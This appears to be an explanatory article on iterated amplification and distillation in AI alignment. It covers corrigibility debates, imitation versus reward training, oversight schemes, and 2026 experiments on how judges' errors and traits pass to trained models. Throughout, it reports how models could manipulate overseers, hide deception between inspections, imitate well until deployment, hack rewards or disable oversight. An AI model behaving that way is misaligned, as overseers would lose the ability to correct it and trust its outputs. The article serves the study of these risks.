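Armstrong argued that an AI is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Suppose the nth model attempts the tasks Tₙ and can choose from the set of policies Pₙ. Armstrong agreed that if this model is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, developers could probably ensure that the next model is also aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ. But the next model is supposed to take on more tasks, Tₙ₊₁, with more options, Pₙ₊₁, and its good behaviour on the old tasks doesn't guarantee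 good behaviour on the new ones.

Armstrong also described how repeated rounds could produce manipulation without anyone intending it. Suppose the human asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops them all as soon as one offers a plan the human likes. Distillation then trains the next model on whatever won approval fastest. Armstrong expected that after a few more rounds, the models would be extremely good at manipulating the human, who would by then be relying on them to check for manipulation. This can happen in pure imitation training, with no explicit reward, because the human's choice among plans already selects for approval. This selection is an optimization pressure in Christiano's sense, and a more exact copy would pass it on more faithfully.

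The human can also be a source of misalignment. Someone in an early round might distrust the people who will oversee later rounds and, with good intentions, use the assistants to find ways of influencing them. Distillation would then teach the manipulation to the next model. Because only imperfect standards guide each step, Armstrong compared the process to a "random walk in the space of minds," with no reason to expect a good end point. He was least sure of his last point, that solving all these problems would make the method unnecessary. He conceded that a limited version might be useful. If around ten rounds could safely produce a system better than people at working out human preferences, that system could help solve the remaining problems.

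One commenter, who had worked with Ought, an organization that studies how people break questions down, thought Armstrong was treating the amplified system too much as a black box. The system divides work into tasks that people can understand, so they could inspect those tasks to find where a problem began, although distillation makes this harder. Wei Dai replied that Armstrong's main source, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the plan, left out the idea meant to keep the process on course. Each model is supposed to try to help its user and keep the user in control, and to correct its own departures from that aim. Dai added that this depends on a human who behaves that way to begin with, and that learning this behavior might be as difficult and as sensitive to error as learning human values.

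### A basin of corrigibility

The idea comes from *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano's essay on assistants that accept correction. An AI with a slightly distorted version of its user's values will build successors that share the distortion, and further errors add to it. A corrigible AI instead wants its successors to share the user's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the user would want its understanding to improve. Christiano concluded that a neighbourhood of imperfect models tends toward the same acceptable outcome. He compared building one AI after another to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where others imagined a balance beam.

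If an AI accepts correction only because doing so serves the long-term goals it shares with its user, and its version of those goals is slightly off, correction becomes an obstacle and the two become adversaries. Christiano's assistant instead lets the user turn it off because the user currently wants to be able to, which it can predict with only a crude model of people. He also argued that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than devising a plan that does.

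A commenter on the 2018 exchange suggested that the breadth of the basin of corrigibility was a major crux between Christiano and Yudkowsky. If the basin is broad, imperfect imitations should be able to land in it and later rounds should keep them there. If it isn't, distillation will probably destroy corrigibility. Alex Zhu asked the same question in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu considered the objection that an instruction passed through a hundred well-meaning assistants will probably be badly distorted when it reaches the last one. Zhu agreed, and said this is why the plan aims for assistants that are extremely cautious about whether they are still helping and that ask when unsure. Corrigibility could become distorted too, but Christiano had a strong intuition that a somewhat corrigible AI wants to become more corrigible.

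The FAQ also says that Christiano relied mainly on reward training for safety, rather than imitation, which gets each new model started. During reward training, the overseer also questions the model about its reasoning. The amplified overseer rarely checks the model thoroughly, but these checks are random and carry severe penalties. This approach answers the worry that details get lost in copying, but it brings back the problems of training for approval, which Yudkowsky valued imitation for avoiding. He expected that a system trained to win the approval of ordinary people would "hack" them if it were much smarter than they were. Zhu answered that the new model would be much weaker than the overseer, so it could not get a harmful plan past a thorough check.

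Christiano acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would still push it out of the basin, so developers would have to choose designs in which those changes are unlikely. He also said that the argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility can't protect against failures of learning. According to Zhu's FAQ, nobody had proved that a broad basin exists or that trained models would stay in it, and Christiano would be "way more pessimistic about his entire agenda" if corrigibility proved fragile or impossible to learn safely.

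The basin can also move as the user's wishes change. An assistant that follows those wishes while gradually changing them may stay in the basin and still lead the user to outcomes they would once have rejected. Armstrong had pointed out that a true summary can steer its reader, and perhaps every summary does. Zhu called persuasion of this kind a potentially severe problem. He compared it to what a brilliant and well-meaning human assistant might do by accident, and said that Christiano's plan did not aim to prevent it.

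Yudkowsky and Christiano both suspected that corrigibility has a simple core. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes one candidate, an AI that reasons as if it were an unfinished design whose makers may have made errors and can fix them unless it interferes. Christiano took this simplicity as a sign that a model could learn corrigibility from supervision of its reasoning. Yudkowsky wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. *Corrigibility* reports his argument that an AI that seemed corrigible while less capable than people might behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it reconsidered the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the model reasons rather than being a rule for it to reconsider. Tests on weak models can't easily settle this, because both men would expect a weak model to look corrigible.

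### The dispute since 2018

*Prize for probable problems* records that a contest for criticisms of Christiano's plan gave its top award, $5,000, to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Yudkowsky's side has become no more optimistic. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because a powerful general problem-solver works around obstacles, and to be corrigible it would have to stop doing so whenever the obstacle is a programmer trying to correct it. Such exceptions are fragile, and on this view a rough copy would drift away from corrigibility. The page adds that simple definitions of corrigible behaviour run into messy difficulties even in toy models.

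Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives what he describes as the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, a toy model in which an AI can either let a human turn it off or prevent this. The AI has five separate goals, each of which always outweighs the ones after it: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The guarantees extend to games of many steps in which the AI sees only part of the situation. This shows that a corrigible design is possible in a simple setting. But the design uses five ranked goals, not a single compact core, and the result doesn't imply that further training would move a network with roughly these goals closer to them.

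*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to the book, questions the book's premise that AI motivations will be alien. Models now first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have to grasp ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This supports Christiano's claim that a model can easily predict what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, since a model can understand honesty without being honest.

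Steven Byrnes doubts that Christiano's method, iterated distillation and amplification, would work well, but in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) he considers Christiano's target, the approval-directed assistant, separately from that method. A broad basin would help any method of training such an assistant, including methods that never copy an amplified overseer.

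## The view that copying the overseer is safer than being rewarded by it

Christiano came to rely mainly on reward training. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought imitation training was safer because of what each kind of training would produce if it succeeded completely. In a post that preceded his 2020 overview of alignment proposals, he called a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs perfectly on it is at least trying to do what people want. The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes, which any group of people would make. Although no real model performs perfectly, an objective can work well for weak models and fail once stronger ones optimize it harder. Hubinger thought this much less likely if even models that score perfectly behave acceptably.

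### The two objectives

For a given question, let q(y) be the probability that Amp(M) writes the answer y, r(y) the score that Amp(M) gives y when it acts as a judge, and p(y) the probability that the trained model gives y. Imitation training minimises

−Σ q(y) log p(y)

while reward training maximises

Σ p(y) r(y)

The first expression is lowest when p equals q, so a perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the overseer would. The second is highest when p puts all its probability on the answer with the top score, however rarely the overseer would write it.

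Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord can raise the rent in the second year, and assume these figures:

| Answer | Overseer writes it (q) | Overseer's score (r) | Perfect imitation gives it | Perfect reward training gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, because clause 14 fixes the rent (correct) | 80% | 0.85 | 80% | 0% |
| Probably not, but ask a lawyer (correct but vague) | 19% | 0.50 | 19% | 0% |
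| Yes, under a statute that does not in fact apply (wrong but persuasive) | 1% | 0.95 | 1% | 100% |

Reward training raises the average score from about 0.78 to 0.95, but it also raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 100%. This happens only because the wrong answer scores higher than the best one. If it scored 0.84, just below the best answer, perfect reward training would give the best answer every time, while imitation would still give it only 80% of the time. Hubinger recognises this advantage of reward training. A model that maximises approval might find ideas no human would have come up with. It might also find bad ideas that sound good, and if these take a long time to fail, reward training will look better than it is.

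Over repeated rounds, perfect imitation leads to HCH, the tree of people consulting one another. Perfect reward training leads to a tree in which each human consults a model that maximises the approval of another human, who consults an earlier model of the same kind, and so on. Hubinger thought developers could reason about people following instructions, but he saw no comparable way to predict what the tree of humans and models would do, or what perfect play in a debate would look like. He considered having the human write an answer first and then score the model's answer by how close it is to their own, which in theory brings back HCH. He was sceptical because the human would still see the model's answer, and a persuasive answer could change how the human judges closeness.

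### What agreement in training leaves open

The argument so far assumes that the model performs perfectly on every possible question. Developers can train on only some of them, and a model that matches the overseer on those may have learned a different aim. DeepMind's strategy calls this failure goal misgeneralization.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this for training by feedback. In their example, a model uses reports of temperature, rainfall and wind to answer questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so nobody can directly check an answer about it. One possible model reports its best guess about the sunshine, and another reports whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators are right throughout training, both models earn the same reward, and their answers differ only when the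 evaluators start making mistakes. Friedl and colleagues conclude that feedback which depends only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect during training. Their proof doesn't show that the dishonest model is more likely. An imitation loss also depends only on the model's outputs, so a perfect score on a limited set of examples leaves a similar doubt.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists three kinds of motivation that could produce the same behaviour in reward training. A model might aim for reward itself, or for lasting influence that it could later use for some other goal. Or it might have a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, such as flattering users. A model with only the habits is unlikely to pursue a new strategy competently after deployment, while one that seeks influence might disable its oversight.

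Researchers can also build this kind of failure on purpose. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they are labelled A and refuses when they are labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The model learned to answer as each of them about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

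Because the researchers planted both characters, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. In their mathematical analysis, if two characters earn the same top reward in training, the one that was more common at the start keeps growing relative to the other, so the outcome depends on where training began. In another version of the experiment, which used years as labels, a model trained on tasks labelled 2025 failed on those labelled 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. This is a problem for any plan that relies on continued training to correct a deployed model, as the debate safety case does.

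A model may be less likely to develop a hidden aim when it is trained by imitation than when it is trained by reward. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) puts the chance that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, causes catastrophic misalignment by itself at 1–5%, down from the 5–10% he gave about two years earlier. He argues that training purely on prediction should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that this has held as models have grown. He worries most about reward training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because gathering resources and influence helps a model succeed at them. Copying Amp(M) is also a prediction task, but if the people inside Amp(M) make long-term plans, a good copy has to reproduce that planning.

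Cohen and Hutter (2025) go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that a system that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever done so. They also answer Yudkowsky's worry that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner that could take over. Such a planner might work out which emails to send to get computers manufactured, but the plan has no effect unless another part of the system sends them.

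Cohen and Hutter consider the worry that a hidden planner could imitate well during training in order to act freely afterwards. They reply that the network would still need a part that works out what the person would do. During training, the planner could contribute only by passing on that part's answer, and a constant setting would do this equally well. They therefore expect training to gradually remove the planner, although they say this argument is not conclusive. The planner would also need beliefs about a world that continues after the current prediction, and those beliefs are of little use for prediction.

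Their argument concerns imitations of humans and the risk of extinction. It applies less well to copies of Amp(M), because after many rounds nobody can say from experience what such a system would or wouldn't do.

### Intermittent oversight

Because imitation alone cannot settle what a model will do on new questions, Hubinger proposed adding regular inspections by the amplified overseer:

1. The developers hold one version of the model fixed and train a new version to imitate a human who consults it.
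2. Before the new version replaces the old one, a human assisted by the old one inspects it. They use transparency tools and try inputs designed to make it misbehave.
3. If they find deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, the developers fix the problem or change their approach. Otherwise the new version becomes the human's assistant and the next round starts.

With this schedule, the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the new model learned to copy. But the new model may be stronger than those systems if it compresses their work into a more efficient form, which Hubinger thought it would have to do for the method to be competitive. Even a weaker model might escape detection if hiding deception is easier than finding it.

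A model could also become deceptive between two inspections and start disguising its reasoning before the second. Hubinger therefore suggested that the overseer check for a simpler property that rules deception out. One candidate is myopia, meaning that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the output's consequences. A model that considered consequences might give simpler, less useful answers to make the human who reads them easier to predict.

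The developers could also continuously add the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe to the imitation loss. Hubinger calls this relaxed adversarial training. It could steer the model away from deception before any appears, but it could also produce a model that has only learned to pass inspection. Because the model is trained to lower the overseer's estimate, this brings some reward training back into imitation. Hubinger thought a model trained entirely on approval might be more prone to deception and harder to inspect, since such training directly rewards fooling the human. But he also thought inspection might work better with such a model, because training it to give more helpful information could make the overseer stronger.

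### People inside the overseer can search too

A year before Hubinger's overview, William Saunders argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019, writing as William_S) that imitation and reward training could produce the same result. His case resembles Armstrong's example of a human who picks among several plans. The human draws many possible answers, asks the amplified system, Amp(M), to rate each one, and keeps the highest-rated answer, which the model learns to imitate. With perfect distillation and unlimited computing power, the model learns to give the answer that Amp(M) rates highest, as it would under reward training.

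The tenant's question shows how little searching this takes. If the human writes one draft, it is the persuasive wrong answer 1% of the time. If the human writes ten independent drafts and keeps the best-rated, the wrong answer wins whenever it appears, which is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10% of the time. With a hundred drafts, it wins 63% of the time. An exact copy of the human who chooses from ten drafts gives the wrong answer just as often as that human does. If the copy then supplies the drafts for another best-of-ten choice, the two rounds of faithful imitation have the same effect as one search through a hundred drafts.

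Wei Dai and another researcher, Rohin Shah, objected in the comments that this wasn't imitation as they understood it. If the overseer searches only a little, out of caution, a faithful imitator should do the same. Shah described Saunders's procedure as reinforcement learning. Saunders answered that he was imitating a human who may do anything, including run such a search. Developers could tell people to limit their searches, but the system might then be hard to keep capable, and somebody would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

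Hubinger responded to such doubts by saying that careful instructions could rule out the dangerous procedures. If the resulting system is then too weak, he considered that a competitiveness problem, not an alignment problem. One commenter pointed out that developers could make any such system safe by telling everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so claiming that HCH is aligned means little without specifying how capable it must be. Hubinger agreed and said he meant that a system of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than misaligned. Another commenter doubted even this, since human societies regularly do things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

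In the same discussion, Saunders noted that developers can also restrict reward training, for instance by automatically discarding any answer outside a class known to be safe. But he agreed with Hubinger that imitation is more likely to be safe by default for problems that people can solve by breaking them into parts without a search. He wanted to use imitation as far as possible and approval only where necessary, though he feared that many problems would require a search for approved answers.

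### Staying close to an imitation

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano raised a different objection to pure imitation. Suppose a human shows a robot how to stack blocks. The human stacks them in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the rest. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over exactly as the human does. If it always stacks the blocks, it never matches what the human did, because it is too slow. If it always knocks them over, it matches the human in 5% of trials, so by many natural measures the best imitation is to fail every time.

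Christiano later explained that he was mainly thinking of models that imitate an amplified overseer. Each round makes the overseer more capable, and eventually the model can no longer copy it exactly. One participant in the discussion suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. Christiano proposed returning to maximisation, for example by having a rater score how well the model's actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

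That brings back the risk of reward hacking, which Wei Dai raised under Saunders's post. Saunders agreed that long training would eventually find the overseer's flaws, and thought imitation had the same problem whenever the overseer searches. He hoped the overseer could examine each answer more thoroughly as the number of answers grew, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but he had not worked out either idea.

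Christiano mentioned two ways to keep reward training close to an imitation. In the first, called quantilization, the model picks at random from the best-scoring part of what the imitation would produce. If that part is the top tenth, no answer becomes more than ten times as common as before, so the wrong answer to the tenant rises from 1% to at most 10%. In the second, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from the imitation. The best model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to

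q(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The wrong answer appears about 3% of the time when β is 0.1 and about 65% of the time when β is 0.02. A heavier penalty preserves more of the safety of imitation but loses more of what reward training could add.

Christiano called such methods "tricky but maybe helpful." He was more concerned that developers have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities anyway. He thought competitive systems would have to search for the highest-scoring action after deployment as well as in training, because such a search is a good algorithm. Amplification also combines individual people's searches, so it too will find weak points. The participant who had raised the issue replied that an overseer can adapt a search to the situation, for example by testing fewer candidates when a question looks risky. In reinforcement learning, developers have to set such limits in advance for every situation.

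In practice, training penalizes the model for diverging from a learned imitation of the overseer, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this weakens the protection. Suppose the overseer would never write a particular wrong answer to a question, but the imitation, trained on few similar questions, assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. A model that always writes that answer has a KL divergence of only about 6.9 nats from the imitation, but an infinite one from the overseer.

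Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that agrees with it until some new kind of event occurs, then maximises reward. Observations made before the event cannot distinguish the two. A variant whose program is 20 bits longer keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, so a model could wait for the event and then follow the variant with a KL divergence from the predictor of roughly 20 bits over its whole lifetime. More training data makes the remaining new events harder to describe, but this protection grows extremely slowly.

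They then fine-tuned a real language model, Mixtral, and found that it exploited the same tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose anchoring the training instead to an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain. In theory this removes the problem, but the exact method requires too much computation, and they had no practical version to test.

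## What a single round of training carries over from the overseer

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of an overseer's trustworthiness an imperfect copy keeps, but in 2018 they had little evidence about what one distillation step loses. Robot learning theorists had already worked out how far small copying errors can spread within a task, though later results have revised their conclusions. Experiments from 2026 trace which of a judge's errors and preferences reach the model it trains.

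### How one mistake leads to others

A model that drafts a lease writes it clause by clause, and each clause depends on the ones before. Suppose the model was trained only on leases the overseer wrote. If it defines "the premises" wrongly in clause 3, it has to write clause 4 for a lease the overseer would never have produced, which its training did not cover.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound for this problem. Let T be the number of steps in a task and e the probability that the copy departs from its teacher at any step, measured in the situations the teacher's own behaviour leads to. If a wrong step adds at most 1 to the loss, a copy that learned from recorded examples can have a total loss up to T²e higher than the teacher's. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the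 extra loss can reach 10 per task, although the copy makes only 0.1 mistakes per task on the teacher's own path. For example, if every step after the first mistake is also wrong, about 90% of tasks contain no mistakes and the rest contain about 51 each, for an average of 4.9 mistakes per task.

The bound is lower if the copy learns from corrections on its own path. In DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues proposed, the copy attempts the task and the teacher records what it would have done in each situation the copy reached. The developers add these records to the training data and train the copy again. If the copy's error rate on its own path is e, the extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to it if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover at once, u is about 1, and the bound is about 0.1 for the same T and e. If one wrong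 step can ruin everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10.

Developers of language models use a similar method called on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher model computes the probability it would have given to each word or word fragment in that answer.

Copying from recordings need not be as bad as the classical bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copies trained with log loss, which penalises a copy by −log p when it gave probability p to the step the teacher took. Added up over a task, this is the penalty for the whole sequence of steps, so training favours copies that get entire tasks right. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected shortfall is at most of the order of

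R log N / n

where n is the number of recorded tasks, N the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and R the most reward a task can bring. The number of steps does not appear. With a billion candidates, 20,000 recorded tasks and R equal to 1, the bound is about 0.001 for tasks of 100 steps or of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The older analysis gives 0.1 for 100 steps. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

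However, growth with the square of T can return if the teacher's behaviour varies at random and reward accumulates at every step. The result also requires that one of the candidates can reproduce the teacher exactly. An amplified overseer does not meet this condition, because it is designed to be more capable than its copy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) covers teachers that the student cannot reproduce. In the worst case, ordinary training on recorded text can make the student's error larger than the best possible copy's by a factor proportional to the length of the task, and no efficient method is likely to do much better from recordings. Whether consulting the teacher during training would help in this setting remains an open question.

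A teacher that sometimes slips is harder to learn from, even if the student could reproduce the teacher's behaviour. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher that acts well with probability 1 − η at each of T steps and otherwise acts at random, and asks how a student can learn the good behaviour without the slips. If the student learns from recordings alone, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᵀ⁺², which becomes a serious problem once η exceeds about 1/T. For a task of 100 steps, this factor is about 3 if the teacher slips once in a hundred steps and about 46,000 if it slips once in ten. At the higher rate, only about one recording in 38,000 is flawless, so the student seldom sees what the teacher does late in a task that has gone well so far. If the student instead performs the task itself and the teacher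 advises at each step, a slip spoils one piece of advice and the task continues. The number of examples needed then grows at most with the square of T.

In one of their experiments, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a reliable teacher, copying its recorded answers was the fastest method that worked. The researchers then gave the teacher a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and made it produce only noise after its first error. Copying its answers now taught the students nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. Students reached perfect accuracy only when they wrote their practice answers by always choosing the most likely next token, as they would in use, instead of sampling. On school mathematics problems, where the teacher was a larger model than the student, every on-policy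 method clearly beat copying, even with the cleaner teacher.

Even a nearly ideal overseer can be a poor source of recorded examples, because a mistake in any sub-answer can end up in the text that the model copies. It would be safer for the overseer to correct the model's own drafts, but a person cannot state a probability for each word, so a learned stand-in would probably have to give most of the advice.

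### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

Reward training avoids the mismatch between recorded and actual situations, but the model must still answer questions that nobody judged it on. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to study what a model carries over from its judge to such questions.

They trained two models, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 billion, to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know." An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not. "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 different test questions. The graders included an answer key, five open models of about the same size as the trained ones, and a much stronger model, Claude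 Sonnet 5.5. The five open models estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer, and accepted it if the estimate was above a threshold.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question. To teach the models to abstain, the researchers raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers and rejected some that it rated very probably correct. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct and the threshold was above 98%.

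Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 former states on a list that the researchers kept out of the training data. After 120 training steps with the strict judge, it refused to name 98% of them, including the capital of the Roman Empire, while it still named almost every present-day capital on the list. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Llama still knew most of the capitals it refused to name. It gave 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know."

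To test whether so few verdicts could be the cause, Yue and Vance built a grader with no judge in it. It repeated another strict judge's rejections on the training questions, except for the twelve known former capitals, whose verdicts the researchers set by hand. They then measured how many of the unseen former capitals each model refused:

| Verdicts on the twelve training answers | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
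|---|---|---|
| None rejected | 31% | 15% |
| Four rejected | 85% | 41% |
| Eight rejected | 91% | 81% |
| All twelve rejected | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, which could differ widely. When the grader rejected none of the twelve training answers, one Llama run refused 9% and the other 54%. The contrast was sharper with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. With that grader, Llama refused 5% of the questions about unseen capitals if all twelve training answers were accepted and 90% if all were rejected. Both versions of the lenient grader also rejected correct answers to 186 other questions, so the test does not show what effect twelve errors would have if the overseer were otherwise faultless.

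The trained model could be more extreme than its judge. In the strictest setting, a judge called OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama model it trained refused 89% of the questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day ones. Across four judges, Llama refused 62–95% of the questions about former states where its own judge would have accepted the answer. The exaggeration can also be harmless. With a lower threshold, OLMo rejected 44% of the answers about former states, but its model refused only 7% of the questions. Llama seems to turn a judge's rejection rate for a kind of question into a nearly yes-or-no rule. Qwen did so less strongly, though it still refused 31–58% of the questions about former states where its judges would have accepted the answer. A more exact copy of the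 judge would have kept more of these answers, so part of the loss is distillation error on top of the judge's own errors.

Adding judges did not help. A majority vote of five told right answers from wrong better than the individual judges did, but at the same strictness it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. Llama then refused to name 95% of the former capitals it had known, and Qwen 85%. The judges came from different developers but made many of the same errors. When one judge rejected a correct answer to questions of this type, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. An amplified overseer that consults several AI assistants could make the same errors they all make.

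### How little of a judge's knowledge reaches new questions

Judges' doubts about a whole kind of question carried over to new questions, but their verdicts on individual answers mostly did not. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary fixed rule. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, no more than chance. The models had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded for each training question, so this form of reward hacking did not carry over to new ones. Behaviour that a model can apply to every question does carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

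Training also transferred little of a judge's correct knowledge to the model. For a baseline, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and had it abstain where the answers agreed least, exactly as often as the trained model abstained. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained by a judge that saw the reference answers scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tracking individual questions showed that the graders' knowledge added about one correct answer per hundred. A reward can only select among answers that the model already gives, and the model has no access to the grader when it answers a new question.

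The researchers did not even need a knowledgeable grader. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on, and for abstaining when too few agreed. On average, the results were within 0.2 points of those from training with the answer key, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former capitals.

These results matter for amplification because each round is supposed to pass the overseer's extra ability on to the next model. Facts about capitals are an unfavourable test, since knowing one capital rarely helps with another. Reward training might pass on more when the task has a general method to learn, as in the 2018 puzzles, although those experiments used imitation.

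### Why average scores hide a lost category

The ordinary test questions included 11 about former capitals that Llama could answer correctly. If it refuses all of them, its share of correct answers falls by about 1.5 percentage points, but its reward falls by only about 0.7 because "I don't know" still earns half credit. To someone looking only at the totals, the model would seem slightly more cautious.

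The strict judges made their models no more cautious than an equally strict grader that rejected correct answers at random. Per 100 new questions, the judges' models withheld 25.5 answers they knew, compared with 26.6 under random rejection. The judges mainly changed which answers the models withheld. In the test with the lenient grader, Llama abstained on 8% of the test questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it rejected them, so the model that had lost the category appeared more willing to answer. Its average reward was 2.6 points lower, but the average doesn't show where the loss occurred.

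Yue and Vance recommend checking a judge before training by counting how often it rejects the untrained model's consistent answers to each kind of question. This count led them to a second category where the trained models lost answers, questions of the form "In what country is X?" On new questions of this kind, the Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of those the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. The figure was 42% for models trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

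For a nearly ideal overseer, the findings are partly reassuring. In six runs with Sonnet as judge, neither model refused to name any capital it had known. Clear losses among the former capitals appeared only at thresholds that forced a judge to reject at least 22% of all correct answers. The rejection rate within a category also matters a great deal. When a grader rejected 80% of the correct answers of one kind, refusals on new questions of that kind rose by 39 percentage points, compared with 10 points when it rejected 50%. An overseer that wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers will probably do little harm if those errors are scattered, but if they include most of the correct answers about market stalls, for example, its model may stop drafting market-stall leases.

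The experiments used short factual answers, fairly small models and a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. The researchers also tried to test for a similar effect in open-ended requests, but could not because the judges' rejections there did not concentrate on particular categories.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher model can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. This is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Students also took on misaligned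 behaviour from misaligned teachers in this way.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Filtering the text for signs of the trait therefore does not remove the cause. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the effect is much weaker between different models. Abilities can also partly transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained only on unrelated text from this teacher explained 38%.

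Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the size of the correction and the instructions that came before a question. In one test, an untrained Qwen model named wolves in 9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 50% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them.

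On-policy distillation does not prevent this transfer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give harmful responses, for example in medical advice, and used them as teachers on harmless prompts. Misalignment passed to students that wrote all the text themselves and received only the teacher's probabilities for their words. Transfer was stronger than when students copied the teacher's answers. These experiments also used LoRA, so they do not contradict the finding that training all the weights may remove the effect.

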